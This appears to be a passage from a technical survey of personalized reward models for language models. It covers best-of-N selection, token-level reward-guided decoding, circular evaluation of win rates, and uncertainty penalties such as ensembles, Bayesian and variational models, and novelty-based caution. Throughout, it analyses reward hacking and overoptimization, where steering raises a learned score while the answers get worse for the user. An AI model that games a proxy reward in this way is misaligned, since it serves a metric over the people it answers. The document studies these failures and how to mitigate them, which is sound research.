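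Zhang and He also asked a general-purpose language model to rate headlines after reading examples of the user's writing. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with ROUGE. On average it ranked the user's real headline 12.7th out of 30, not much better than the 15.5 expected by chance. They conclude that such models can't recognize a person's style from limited examples. But a good judge of headlines might prefer one the user didn't write, and stronger models may do better.

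### Varying the number of choices and the number of candidates

Few experiments on learning from a user's choices vary both k and N. Ma, Gao and colleagues kept N at 16 throughout their test on Personalized RewardBench. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used extra computation to score each answer several times rather than to generate more answers.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) varied N while keeping k at 30. Its method, like PReF, uses a weighted sum of base reward functions. Each simulated user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or share of adverbs, and these preferences defined the true reward. The method didn't have access to the 13 properties, so it had to learn its base functions from other simulated users' choices.

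For 500 new users, a personalized reward and a pooled reward model each selected one answer from the same N candidates. The personalized selection won more often, and its lead grew as N rose to 40. Because this comparison is relative, it doesn't show whether the personalized selections kept improving. The lead would also grow if they stayed the same and the pooled model's selections got worse.

In a separate test without search, Barreto and colleagues varied k, the number of choices. The personalized reward predicted 59% of a new user's preferences after 5 choices, 71% after 10, 77% after 30 and 79% after 90. They didn't run best-of-N with the less accurate rewards, so the experiment can't show whether users with fewer choices benefit less from a large N.

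Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, varied both numbers but tried only two values of N. Their program generates a fixed pool of answers to the user's question, asks the user to compare a few pairs from that pool, and fits a reward with one weight for each of the 64 numbers in an answer's embedding. It then returns the answer with the highest estimated reward. The test used ten questions about food, such as what to cook for dinner. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the users, with three personas for each question.

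The table shows how often the simulated user preferred the selected answer to the language model's ordinary answer, when the program picked the pairs at random:

| Choices k | N = 20 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random answer) | 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 87% | 72% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% |

Selecting from the larger pool gave worse answers at every k, and the difference shrank from 15 percentage points after 5 choices to 7 after 20. Overoptimization would produce this pattern. A method that picks the pairs more carefully reached 87% with 5 choices and 97% with 20, so the larger pool contained good answers.

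A simpler explanation is that users had already seen much of the smaller pool. Five random pairs contain about 8 of the 20 answers, and twenty pairs contain nearly 18, so the program could do well by returning an answer that the user had already picked. In a pool of 1,000, twenty pairs cover at most 4% of the answers, so the program has to predict the user's opinion of answers she hasn't seen. The two pools may also have differed in their mix of answers. The researchers had GPT-4o write half of the smaller pool to suit a variety of interests, but they don't describe the make-up of the larger one.

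The standard errors are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the 7-point difference after 20 choices is uncertain. These errors may also be too small, because the 150 results for each figure come from testing the same 30 combinations of question and persona five times.

Pădurean and colleagues also tested their system with 960 people, using only small pools. When participants followed their own tastes and the program picked pairs at random, they preferred the selected answer about food to the ordinary one 73% of the time after 5 choices and 77% after 10, with N = 20. For images, with N = 40, they preferred the selected image 78% of the time after 10 choices and 79% after 20. A random candidate won 42% to 44% of the time. A few choices were enough to make a small search worthwhile, but the experiment didn't test whether a larger search would have given participants better or worse results.

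## Steering word by word, and judging the result with the same reward

### One token at a time

Best-of-N applies the reward to finished answers and discards all but one. Reward-guided decoding applies it at every token, so the program writes only one answer, but it has to score text that isn't finished. At each step, ARGS picks the token with the highest total of log-probability plus w times the reward of the resulting fragment. (Some papers write λ for w, but here λ already stands for the user weights.)

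Scoring ten candidate tokens at each step requires 1,280 reward scores for a 128-token answer, the longest that Khanov and colleagues allowed, compared with ten scores for best-of-10. Any step can favour a token whose score is too high, and later steps build on that token because the program never revises earlier tokens.

### Why scoring unfinished text adds error

Reward models usually learn from comparisons of complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this training does not constrain the scores they give to unfinished answers. In their example, a reward model scores every complete answer correctly and gives zero to every fragment. It would predict people's choices perfectly, but decoding with it would follow the reference model until the last token.

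Base reward functions have the same problem. Every answer is short after ten tokens, so a brevity score can hardly distinguish an answer that is about to end from one that will run for pages. Similarly, a score for citing sources can't count sources that an answer will list only at the end.

Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on the beginnings of answers as well, treating the first few tokens of a chosen answer as better than the first few of the rejected one. This ranking may be wrong for a single pair, since both answers could begin equally well. With enough data, however, a fragment's score reflects how likely it is to lead to a preferred answer. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to those from ARGS in 73% of cases. In dialogue, best-of-10 remained stronger, and the new method won 36% of comparisons against it and tied 11%.

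Other methods define a fragment's score differently. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a fragment by the best complete answer it could lead to. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) train a second language model and use its log-probabilities as rewards. Each token then has its own reward, and an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

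### The reward weight takes the place of N

In theory, reward-guided decoding aims for a distribution in which

p_steered(y) is proportional to p_reference(y) × exp(w·r(y)).

This distribution maximizes the average estimated reward minus 1/w times the KL divergence from the reference model, so a larger w lets it move further from that model. Decoding token by token only approximates this distribution, but the exact version shows how w controls the strength of the search.

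Suppose the estimated reward, s, is standard normal across the reference model's answers. Steering with weight w then raises the average of s from 0 to w and produces a KL divergence of w²/2 from the reference model. The earlier user who likes brevity up to a point has a true reward of s − 0.25s², which averages w − 0.25(w² + 1) after steering.

| Weight w | Estimated reward | Candidates that best-of-N needs for the same estimated reward | True reward |
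|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | about 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | about 27 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | about 450 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | about 18,000 | −0.25 |

The true reward peaks at w = 2, and at w = 4 the answers are no better than unsteered ones. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 has roughly the same effect as going from 27 candidates to 18,000. Generating candidates takes compute, which keeps N down in practice, but a larger w takes no extra compute, so it is much easier to overshoot with w.

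Scaling up the fitted reward has the same effect as raising w, so the choice of regularizer also matters. In the earlier example, changing the regularizer raised the brevity weight from 1.18 to 4.67. With w = 1 and brevity measured in standard deviations, a weight of 1.18 would improve this user's answers, while 4.67 would make them worse than unsteered ones.

In experiments, Khanov and colleagues found that as the weight w increased, the average estimated reward itself rose and then declined, perhaps because a large w favours tokens that score well immediately but lead to a worse answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call this over-steering and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which the estimated reward rises while an independent judge rates the answers lower.

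They observed reward hacking when they ran ARGS with a pooled reward model on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using weights from 0.5 to 2. They saw none at 0.5. At larger weights, the estimated reward was higher, but GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as good as the unsteered one in fewer than 40% of cases. Capping the reward at 2 for each token prevented the problem but lowered the estimated reward. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of the exact distribution can't exceed wB, so a cap limits how far steering can move the distribution.

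### Drift: a reward built from named attributes

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of scoring fragments by building the reward from attributes that a language model can already express. A small model computes each token's log-probability in the same text under two instructions, such as "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant". The score for "emotional" is the increase in log-probability under the second instruction. This score exists for every token and needs no training.

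Drift starts with 41 attributes. For each one, it adds up the differences in score between the user's chosen and rejected answers, then scales the vector of totals to length 1 to get the user weights. Apart from the scaling, this is the heavily regularized fit described earlier. During decoding, Drift takes the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, and adds their weighted scores to the main model's score for each token. Because the vector always has length 1, a user who has made five choices gets weights as large overall as one who has made five hundred, even though five choices provide much less evidence of what a user prefers.

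Kim and colleagues tested Drift on personas simulated by GPT-4, with 100 choices from each. A separate reward model, trained on thousands of choices from the same persona, judged the answers. With a main model of 8 billion parameters, Drift's answers beat unsteered ones 61% of the time. ARGS and best-of-10, using an ordinary reward model fitted to the same 100 choices, beat them only 51% and 53% of the time. With equal data, Drift's assumptions about what users might care about helped more than switching between ARGS and best-of-N.

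There is less evidence from real people. Kim and colleagues tested how well Drift predicts the choices of six PRISM participants, but those participants never judged Drift's answers. In the version of their paper published in November 2025, Kim and colleagues describe Drift's performance as comparable to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more modest claim than in their preprint.

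### Ranking accuracy and steering

A developer choosing among per-user reward models would normally pick the one that predicts the most choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether that model also steers best. They compared pooled reward models with several per-user methods, including PReF, LoRe, VPL and MPU, which fits a small network for each user. The new users came from three datasets:

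| Dataset | New users | Average choices per new user | Parameters of the steered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 31 | 100 | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
| PRISM (conversations) | 139 | 14.5 | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP (titles of papers) | 126 | 49 | 0.5 to 7 billion |

Each user's choices were split between fitting and testing. The reward models were small, with at most half a billion parameters.

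Besides ordinary ranking accuracy, Rezk and colleagues measured what they call policy accuracy. For each token in an existing answer, they add its log-probability to w times the reward of the text up to that token, then sum these values over the whole answer. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher total.

On TLDR, LoRe had a ranking accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. MPU had a ranking accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% that the unsteered models achieved. Across methods, Kendall's τ between the two measures was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the steered model. This coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

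With only eight methods, unrelated rankings would typically produce a τ of about 0.29, positive or negative, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. Policy accuracy also depends on length, because longer answers add more terms to the total. Rezk and colleagues used the average per token instead for the unsteered models, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable.

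On PRISM, the pooled reward model ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, more than any per-user model. PReF came closest with 74.3%. These figures use only one test pair per user. On the full test set, the pooled model scored 64.5% and PReF 62.7%.

LoRe scored 56.5% on the full set, compared with 71.0% in its developers' own test. Rezk and colleagues report that problems in preparing the dataset affected the published figure and that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce it. This may explain why the two earlier tests on PRISM disagreed about LoRe. Rezk and colleagues also didn't copy LoRe exactly, since they trained it without the existing reward model that its developers had started from. PReF was also at a disadvantage, because it needs overlapping judgments that the original PRISM data lacks.

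Ma, Gao and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy as a guide. They found that accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks does, although its correlation with best-of-N results was weak.

### Comparing steered answers with what users wrote

Policy accuracy still evaluates only existing answers, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test new ones. The task is to write a title for a paper's abstract. The user is the paper's author, and the paper's real title serves as the reference. ROUGE-1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, stands in for the true reward.

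In each training pair, the chosen answer is the author's title and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. A reward model can therefore often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style. This probably helps explain why the pooled models ranked about 85% of pairs correctly.

Rezk and colleagues also compared each method's steered answers with unsteered ones, judging both with the same reward used for steering. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The second pooled model averages its reward over all tokens, and LoRe-Alt and MPU-Avg are variants of LoRe and MPU.

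| Reward | Type | Ranking accuracy | Win rate by its own score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | pooled | 83.9% | 100.0% | 43.3 |
| Standard reward model | pooled | 85.0% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Averaged over tokens | pooled | 84.7% | 89.4% | 36.4 |
| LoRe-Alt | per-user | 85.0% | 96.3% | 39.7 |
| LoRe | per-user | 65.6% | 73.8% | 45.1 |
| MPU-Avg | per-user | 67.3% | 70.1% | 45.2 |
| MPU | per-user | 65.3% | 61.5% | 44.8 |
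| PReF | per-user | 51.5% | 56.1% | 45.0 |
| VPL | per-user | 43.6% | 50.5% | 36.0 |
| None (unsteered) | – | – | – | 44.9 |

GenARM raised its own score for practically every title, but slightly reduced the titles' average overlap with those the authors wrote. At the other three model sizes, its ROUGE-1 was within half a point of the unsteered model's.

### Why the win rates mislead

Using the same reward to steer answers and to judge them is called circular evaluation. If a reward assigned every possible answer a fixed random number, steering would still find answers with high numbers, and comparing answers by those numbers would show a large improvement. Under the exact distribution given earlier, the average estimated reward rises with w at a rate equal to the reward's variance, whatever the reward measures. A high win rate therefore shows that steering raised the score, but it is weak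 evidence that the user would notice any benefit.

GenARM is an especially clear case because its reward is the log-probability under a second language model, and steering multiplies the two models' token probabilities. So the steered titles are bound to be more probable under the second model than titles written without it.

Rezk and colleagues interpret the high win rates as severe reward hacking. The pooled model that averages over tokens fits this description, since its titles won 89% of comparisons by its own score while ROUGE-1 fell by more than eight points. LoRe-Alt looks similar, but its ROUGE-1 had a standard deviation of nine points across training runs, so a few very bad runs may account for the drop.

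The standard pooled model doesn't fit so well. Its scores on ROUGE-1 and two other similarity measures were practically identical to those of LoRe and MPU-Avg at all four model sizes. Three different rewards would be unlikely to give the same results if they influenced the titles much. The small gain over the unsteered model may come from always taking the highest-scoring token, which a run with w = 0 could check. But the win rates for these nearly equivalent sets of titles were 99.9%, 73.8% and 70.1%, so they depended more on which reward was used to judge the titles than on the titles themselves.

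Rezk and colleagues also found slightly negative correlations between ROUGE-1 and each of the other three measures (ranking accuracy, policy accuracy and win rate), with Kendall's τ between −0.19 and −0.02. They suggest this points to reward hacking. But with nine methods, two unrelated measures would typically have a τ of about 0.27 in either direction by chance. The three measures failed to identify the best method, but the data don't show that methods scoring better on them wrote worse titles.

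The inflated win rates don't have an obvious link to scarce user data. Three of the four highest came from pooled rewards, which were fitted to roughly 24,000 choices. Several rewards fitted to individual users barely changed the output, and their win rates were lower. Rezk and colleagues didn't vary the number of choices per user, so they can't show whether more choices would have helped. They also didn't measure what happens as w grows. They tuned w for each reward model because the models' scores differed in scale, and on Pref-LaMP the tuning criterion included ROUGE-1, which would tend to rule out weights that badly damaged the titles. The study is strong evidence against trusting gains measured by the same reward that steered the output, but much weaker evidence about how a small number of choices affects steering.

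### Finding an independent judge

Khanov and colleagues reported that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56%, but they scored the answers with the same reward model that steered them. They also had GPT-4 compare steered answers with ordinary ones, and it rated the steered answer at least as good 64.3% of the time. The second figure is better evidence, although it includes ties.

A second reward model could also judge the answers, but reward models often disagree. Wang, Lin and colleagues had three of them rank ten answers to each prompt. One model disagreed with the second on 31% of pairs and with the third on 40%. It picked the same best answer as they did for only 36% and 20% of prompts, respectively, compared with 10% if it had picked at random. An answer that wins under one reward may therefore lose under another, and neither result would show what a particular user wants.

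*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared reward models with human ratings of personalized answers and found a rank correlation of only about 0.3. The stronger language models it tested as judges did about as well. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so the paper recommends that, ideally, the user who receives the answer judge it. ROUGE-1 avoids the circularity of judging with the same reward, but it measures only overlap in wording.

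### Putting the user's examples in the prompt

A program can also personalize answers without a reward by putting examples of the user's preferences in the prompt for the language model to imitate. Rezk and colleagues tried this on Pref-LaMP with eight examples, chosen at random or for their relevance to the new abstract. The table shows ROUGE-1 for the titles.

| Parameters | Unsteered | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Relevant examples |
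|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

The smallest model did slightly worse with examples than without them. The largest gained 3.4 points from relevant examples, while the best reward added only half a point. Using more than eight examples improved the larger models' titles further. Even the largest model here is small by 2026 standards, so if this trend continues, examples should help the models people now use more than a reward does.

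*PrefReward* (2026) reports the opposite result for two older models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2B-IT. Steering with a reward built from each user's preferences beat using retrieved examples on all three of the paper's measures. The paper attributes this partly to irrelevant material among the retrieved texts. So the better method may depend on how well a model uses a long prompt.

The examples in Pref-LaMP also contain more information than a user's choices normally would. Each includes a title the author wrote, which gives the model a direct sample of the author's style. A user who picks between two answers from a language model supplies no writing of her own, so the model has to infer her taste from the difference between the two answers. The reward models that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested often failed to do this.

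## Estimating uncertainty and penalizing answers with uncertain scores

A fitted reward gives each candidate one score, which doesn't show whether the user's choices support it or the regularizer determined it because the choices gave too little information. An uncertainty penalty also needs an estimate of how far off the score may be.

### What a score can be uncertain about

A candidate's score can be wrong because the user's weights are wrong or because the base functions misjudge the answer. More choices from the user mainly improve the weights.

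The user's own inconsistency is separate from uncertainty about her weights. If she picks the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, more choices will confirm the 60% without making her next pick more predictable. Inconsistency makes her weights slower to fit, but it isn't in itself a reason to avoid a candidate, because the estimated reward already reflects how weak the preference is. Apparent inconsistency can also be a preference that the base functions don't capture, such as wanting formal answers about work and casual ones about everything else.

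*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers a reward to account for both the model's uncertainty and uncertainty in people's preferences. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the tests used a simple simulated grid world, not language models.

### The variance of a fitted score

The logistic fit provides an estimate of the uncertainty about the weights at almost no extra cost. The fit maximizes the log-probability of the user's choices minus the penalty (β/2)|λ|². If this quantity falls steeply on either side of its peak, the choices determine the weights well. If it is nearly flat, many other weights fit almost as well. The second derivative of ln sigmoid(z) is −p(1 − p), where p = sigmoid(z), so the steepness in every direction is given by the matrix

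H = βI + p₁(1 − p₁)d₁d₁ᵀ + … + p_k(1 − p_k)d_kd_kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, d_i is φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) for choice i, and p_i is the probability that the fitted reward gives to that choice. Treating the peak as a bell curve gives a posterior for the weights with mean λ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. A candidate's score is λ·φ, so its variance is

φᵀH⁻¹φ.

Take the earlier user who picked the shorter answer in all five pairs, with β = 1 and a fitted brevity weight of 1.18. Each choice had a fitted probability of 0.76 and adds 0.18 to the brevity entry of H, which comes to 1.90. No pair differed in formality, so the formality entry stays at β, which is 1. The variance of a score is therefore brevity²/1.90 + formality². For the two candidates from the earlier example, this gives:

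| Candidate | Brevity | Formality | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Estimate minus one standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 2.36 | 2.09 | 0.27 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1 |

Penalizing the estimate for uncertainty changes the selection from A to B, which the user likes better. This happens whenever the penalty is more than about 0.87 times the standard deviation.

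The penalty worked here because this user happens to dislike formal answers. A casual candidate with a brevity of 2 and a formality of −1.5 has the same estimated reward and standard deviation as A, so the penalty would reject it too, although its true reward is 5. The variance reflects the fact that her choices never tested formality, but it doesn't indicate whether she likes or dislikes it. This agrees with the earlier result that a correct posterior mean needs no penalty.

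The size of the penalty also depends on the assumed regularization strength, β. The variance of the formality weight comes entirely from the regularizer and equals 1/β, so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise the variance from 1 to 10, even though her choices are the same.

The uncertainty penalty also depends on where each trait's zero is set. User choices determine scores only up to an added constant, so variance is meaningful only for differences between answers. If the program measures traits from an arbitrary zero, the penalty will favour candidates that happen to lie near that zero. Measuring traits from the average candidate for the prompt avoids this.

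The result also depends on whether the program subtracts a standard deviation or a variance. Along a single trait, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the score, so the shortest answer still wins, as in the earlier brevity example. The variance grows with the square of the score. Subtracting half the variance gives a score of 1.18s − 0.26s² for brevity s, which peaks at s = 2.2, close to that user's optimum of 2. This match is a coincidence, because after twenty unanimous choices the weight would be larger and its variance smaller, moving the peak to about 6.2 and again favouring answers that are far too short.

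### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for the size of the penalty. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of an answer's possible rewards toward low values, but who pays a price in proportion to the KL divergence of the shift. If the reward is r and w is the reward weight from the previous section, the worst average the adversary can achieve is

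−(1/w) ln E[e^(−w·r)],

where E stands for the average over the original distribution. For a normal distribution this equals the mean minus w/2 times the variance. As w approaches zero, it becomes the plain mean, and as w grows without limit, it becomes the lowest possible reward.

The normal version can penalize an answer too much when the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. With w = 3, the exact formula gives −1.46, but the mean minus 1.5 times the variance is −2.64, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

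Whether to penalize uncertainty depends on the starting assumptions. The rule subtracts variance because it assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that treating a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal, and averaging over the uncertainty, instead leads to the mean plus w/2 times the variance. They also set the adversary's penalty equal to the penalty for departing from the reference model only for simplicity, and best-of-N has no w, so a developer still has to choose the multiple by testing.

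### Ensembles and the errors their members share

The first penalties for language models used ensembles, groups of reward models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same pretrained language model and varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting half their variance from the average.

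The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization with either clean or noisy labels, while the plain average showed some with noisy labels. At N = 12,500, ensembles achieved up to about 30% more gold reward than single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% more with noisy ones. The plain average also achieved the 30% gain, so much of the benefit came from using five models rather than from the penalty.

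A variance calculated from five scores is also very rough. According to Hahami and colleagues, its relative error is about 71%, so two candidates with equally uncertain scores may receive very different penalties.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on comparisons made by people and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. At the largest model size, all 25 reward models were about 71% accurate on ordinary pairs of Reddit summaries. But two reward models with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

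In one summarization experiment, reward models selected summaries from up to 64 candidates, and a larger reward model compared these with unselected summaries. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons, rising to 87.3% when the scores of five models with the same pretraining were averaged and 90% when the five had different pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average worked about as well as averaging alone, and using the lowest score was worse overall.

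Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used these ensembles for reinforcement learning, an assistant came to write roughly half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the training data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. All the members gave these features high scores, so their disagreement could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

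Suppose each ensemble member's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.75 is common to all members and 0.25 is specific to that member. Averaging five members reduces the variance only to 0.80. Their disagreement reflects only the 0.25, so a penalty based on it misses most of the error.

Per-user rewards built from the same base functions share any errors in those functions. Suppose a program draws a hundred sets of weights from the user's posterior and treats the resulting rewards as an ensemble. If the network that scores formality wrongly rates a parody of a legal letter as formal, all hundred rewards will contain that error. The variance formula φᵀH⁻¹φ has the same limitation because it treats the base function scores, φ, as exact. More choices from the user reduce the calculated variance but not the error in φ.

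HyRe's 100 heads all use one language model, so their disagreement can't reveal errors in what that model computes. Training several complete sets of base functions, each from a different pretrained model, would expose more of these errors but multiply the compute required. An intermediate option is to give each ensemble member small trainable additions throughout the network (LoRA adapters). *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which such ensembles limited reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in a linear last layer.

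### Bayesian and distributional reward models

A Bayesian reward model estimates uncertainty without training several networks. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply a close relative of the formula above to a pooled reward model. If e is the embedding of an answer, they bound the error in its score by a constant plus

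b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M is a regularizer plus the sum of eeᵀ over every answer in the training comparisons, and b depends on the data and the desired level of confidence. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. They attribute this part of the error to the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that the embeddings come from much broader training.

M adds up the answers themselves, while H adds up the differences between chosen and rejected answers. If both answers in all five of the user's pairs had a formality of 1.5, that level of formality would count as very familiar under M, even though her choices give no evidence of whether she likes it. For a per-user reward, H is therefore the better measure of how much the user's choices show about her preferences, while M is the better measure of whether a candidate resembles anything she has seen.

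In reinforcement learning with a gold reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that their uncertainty measure rose as the gap between the estimated and gold rewards grew. It tracked the gap better than disagreement among three smaller reward models with about the same total size. They then trained with human comparisons and subtracted the measure from each answer's reward. On Reddit summaries, the resulting model won 50% of comparisons against a model trained the standard way and lost 30%. In dialogue, it won 33.5% and lost 27%. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the answers.

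Distributional reward models output a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. Hahami and colleagues list several. One, from 2025 by Wangtao Sun and colleagues, extends the Bradley-Terry model in this way and penalizes the language model during training when the distribution is wide.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) brings the idea closer to personalization with a reward model that reads a few example choices in its prompt. The model outputs a Beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) for the probability that someone with the preferences shown in those choices would pick answer A over answer B. With mean μ and concentration τ, the distribution has variance μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

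This distinguishes inconsistent choices from a lack of information about people's preferences. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 49, the standard deviation is 0.07, which means that people with these preferences pick each answer about equally often. If τ is 3 instead, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the true probability could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

In practice, the concentration τ may provide little information about a particular candidate. During training, a penalty pulls the distribution toward a uniform one, but less strongly when the prompt contains more examples. With the penalty at full strength, the training loss for a pair is lowest when τ = k + 2, where k is the number of examples. This gives τ = 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen, whether or not the examples are relevant to the new pair. A score penalty based on τ would therefore depend mostly on the number of examples, which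 is the same for every candidate.

Prediction accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples. This improvement is evidence that the model can pick up a criterion from examples. Because the benchmark doesn't involve individual users, the improvement isn't evidence that the model can learn one person's taste.

### Variational reward factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* applies these ideas to weighted base functions. Its method, VRF, represents each user as a 64-dimensional normal distribution. The mean represents the user's preferences, and the spread represents the uncertainty about them.

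VRF uses a neural network to convert each of the user's choices into a Gaussian, then multiplies the Gaussians together. The mean of the product is an average that gives more weight to more certain choices. In one dimension, if one choice gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 1 and another gives a mean of 3 with a variance of 0.25, the combined mean is 2.6 and the combined variance is 0.2. The combined variance falls with each additional choice and doesn't depend on how far apart the means are. So two choices that contradict each other produce as much certainty as two that agree, unless the network gave one of them a high variance.

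Each base function also has a Gaussian in the same space. To get the user weights, VRF calculates the squared Wasserstein distance between the user's Gaussian and each base function's:

distance² = (|μ_user − μ_base|² + |σ_user − σ_base|²)/64,

where μ is the centre and σ the list of standard deviations. Closer base functions get larger weights, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. One might expect a user about whom little is known to get nearly equal weights, but the formula doesn't ensure this. If all the base functions had the same spread, the second term would be the same for each of them and would cancel out, and the user's uncertainty would have no effect on the weights.

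The third element is a softened version of the Bradley-Terry loss. Let m be the weighted average of the differences that the base functions give between two answers, and v the weighted variance of those differences. VRF predicts a preference with probability

sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

If two base functions with equal weights give differences of 3 and −1, then m = 1 and v = 4, and the predicted probability falls from 73% to 65%. The variance v measures how much the base functions conflict, not how uncertain the weights are. The prediction therefore moves toward 50% by the same amount whether we know that the user cares equally about two conflicting traits or know little about the user.

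VRF's probabilities were much better calibrated than a pooled reward model's on PRISM. Its expected calibration error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the pooled model. This error is calculated by grouping predictions by their stated probability and averaging the gap between that probability and how often the predictions are right. On Reddit summaries, VRF's error was lower than the pooled model's with 100 training choices from each known user (0.076 compared with 0.135), but slightly higher with 150 (0.122 compared with 0.116). Since the comparison is with a pooled model, it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty and how much from personalizing at all.

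VRF improved accuracy modestly, predicting 61.6% of new PRISM users' choices correctly, compared with 60.8% for PAL and 60.2% for the pooled model. Without the softened loss, its accuracy fell to 58.1%. VRF was the most accurate method at every number of reference pairs tested, from 1 to 9 (these are the choices used to infer a new user's weights). Its lead over PAL was largest with a single pair, at 1.9%, probably because the shared base functions allow one choice to place a user near a familiar type.

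VRF was also the best method in a best-of-N test with N = 8, even for users with only three to five reference pairs. GPT-5 mini wrote the candidates, and GPT-5.1 used the user's profile to compare each method's selection with the pooled model's. But each candidate followed a style that described one of VRF's base functions, which probably favoured VRF. Because N was fixed, the test also can't show whether VRF delays overoptimization. VRF uses uncertainty in training and in setting the weights, but it selects by the ordinary weighted sum, so it doesn't penalize uncertain candidates.

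### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Yu and colleagues address errors in the scoring network itself by penalizing candidates that are unlike typical answers. They call their method caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a program for finding unfamiliar situations.

One method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce a reward model's internal activations as it processes an answer. The predictor was trained on the reference model's ordinary responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and needed no labels. It is less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error serves as a measure of how unfamiliar an answer is. When choosing among answers, the program subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward.

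The true reward was whether the answer was correct. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

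The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two sets, although the predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. In one example, the reward model ranked a long but wrong solution first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The predictor's design mattered more than the exact size of the penalty. With the two scores on the same scale, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 80% to 81% when the penalty had 60% or 80% of the total weight. When the predictor instead learned to reproduce the output of a random network, accuracy never exceeded 75%. More powerful predictors did slightly worse than simple ones, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

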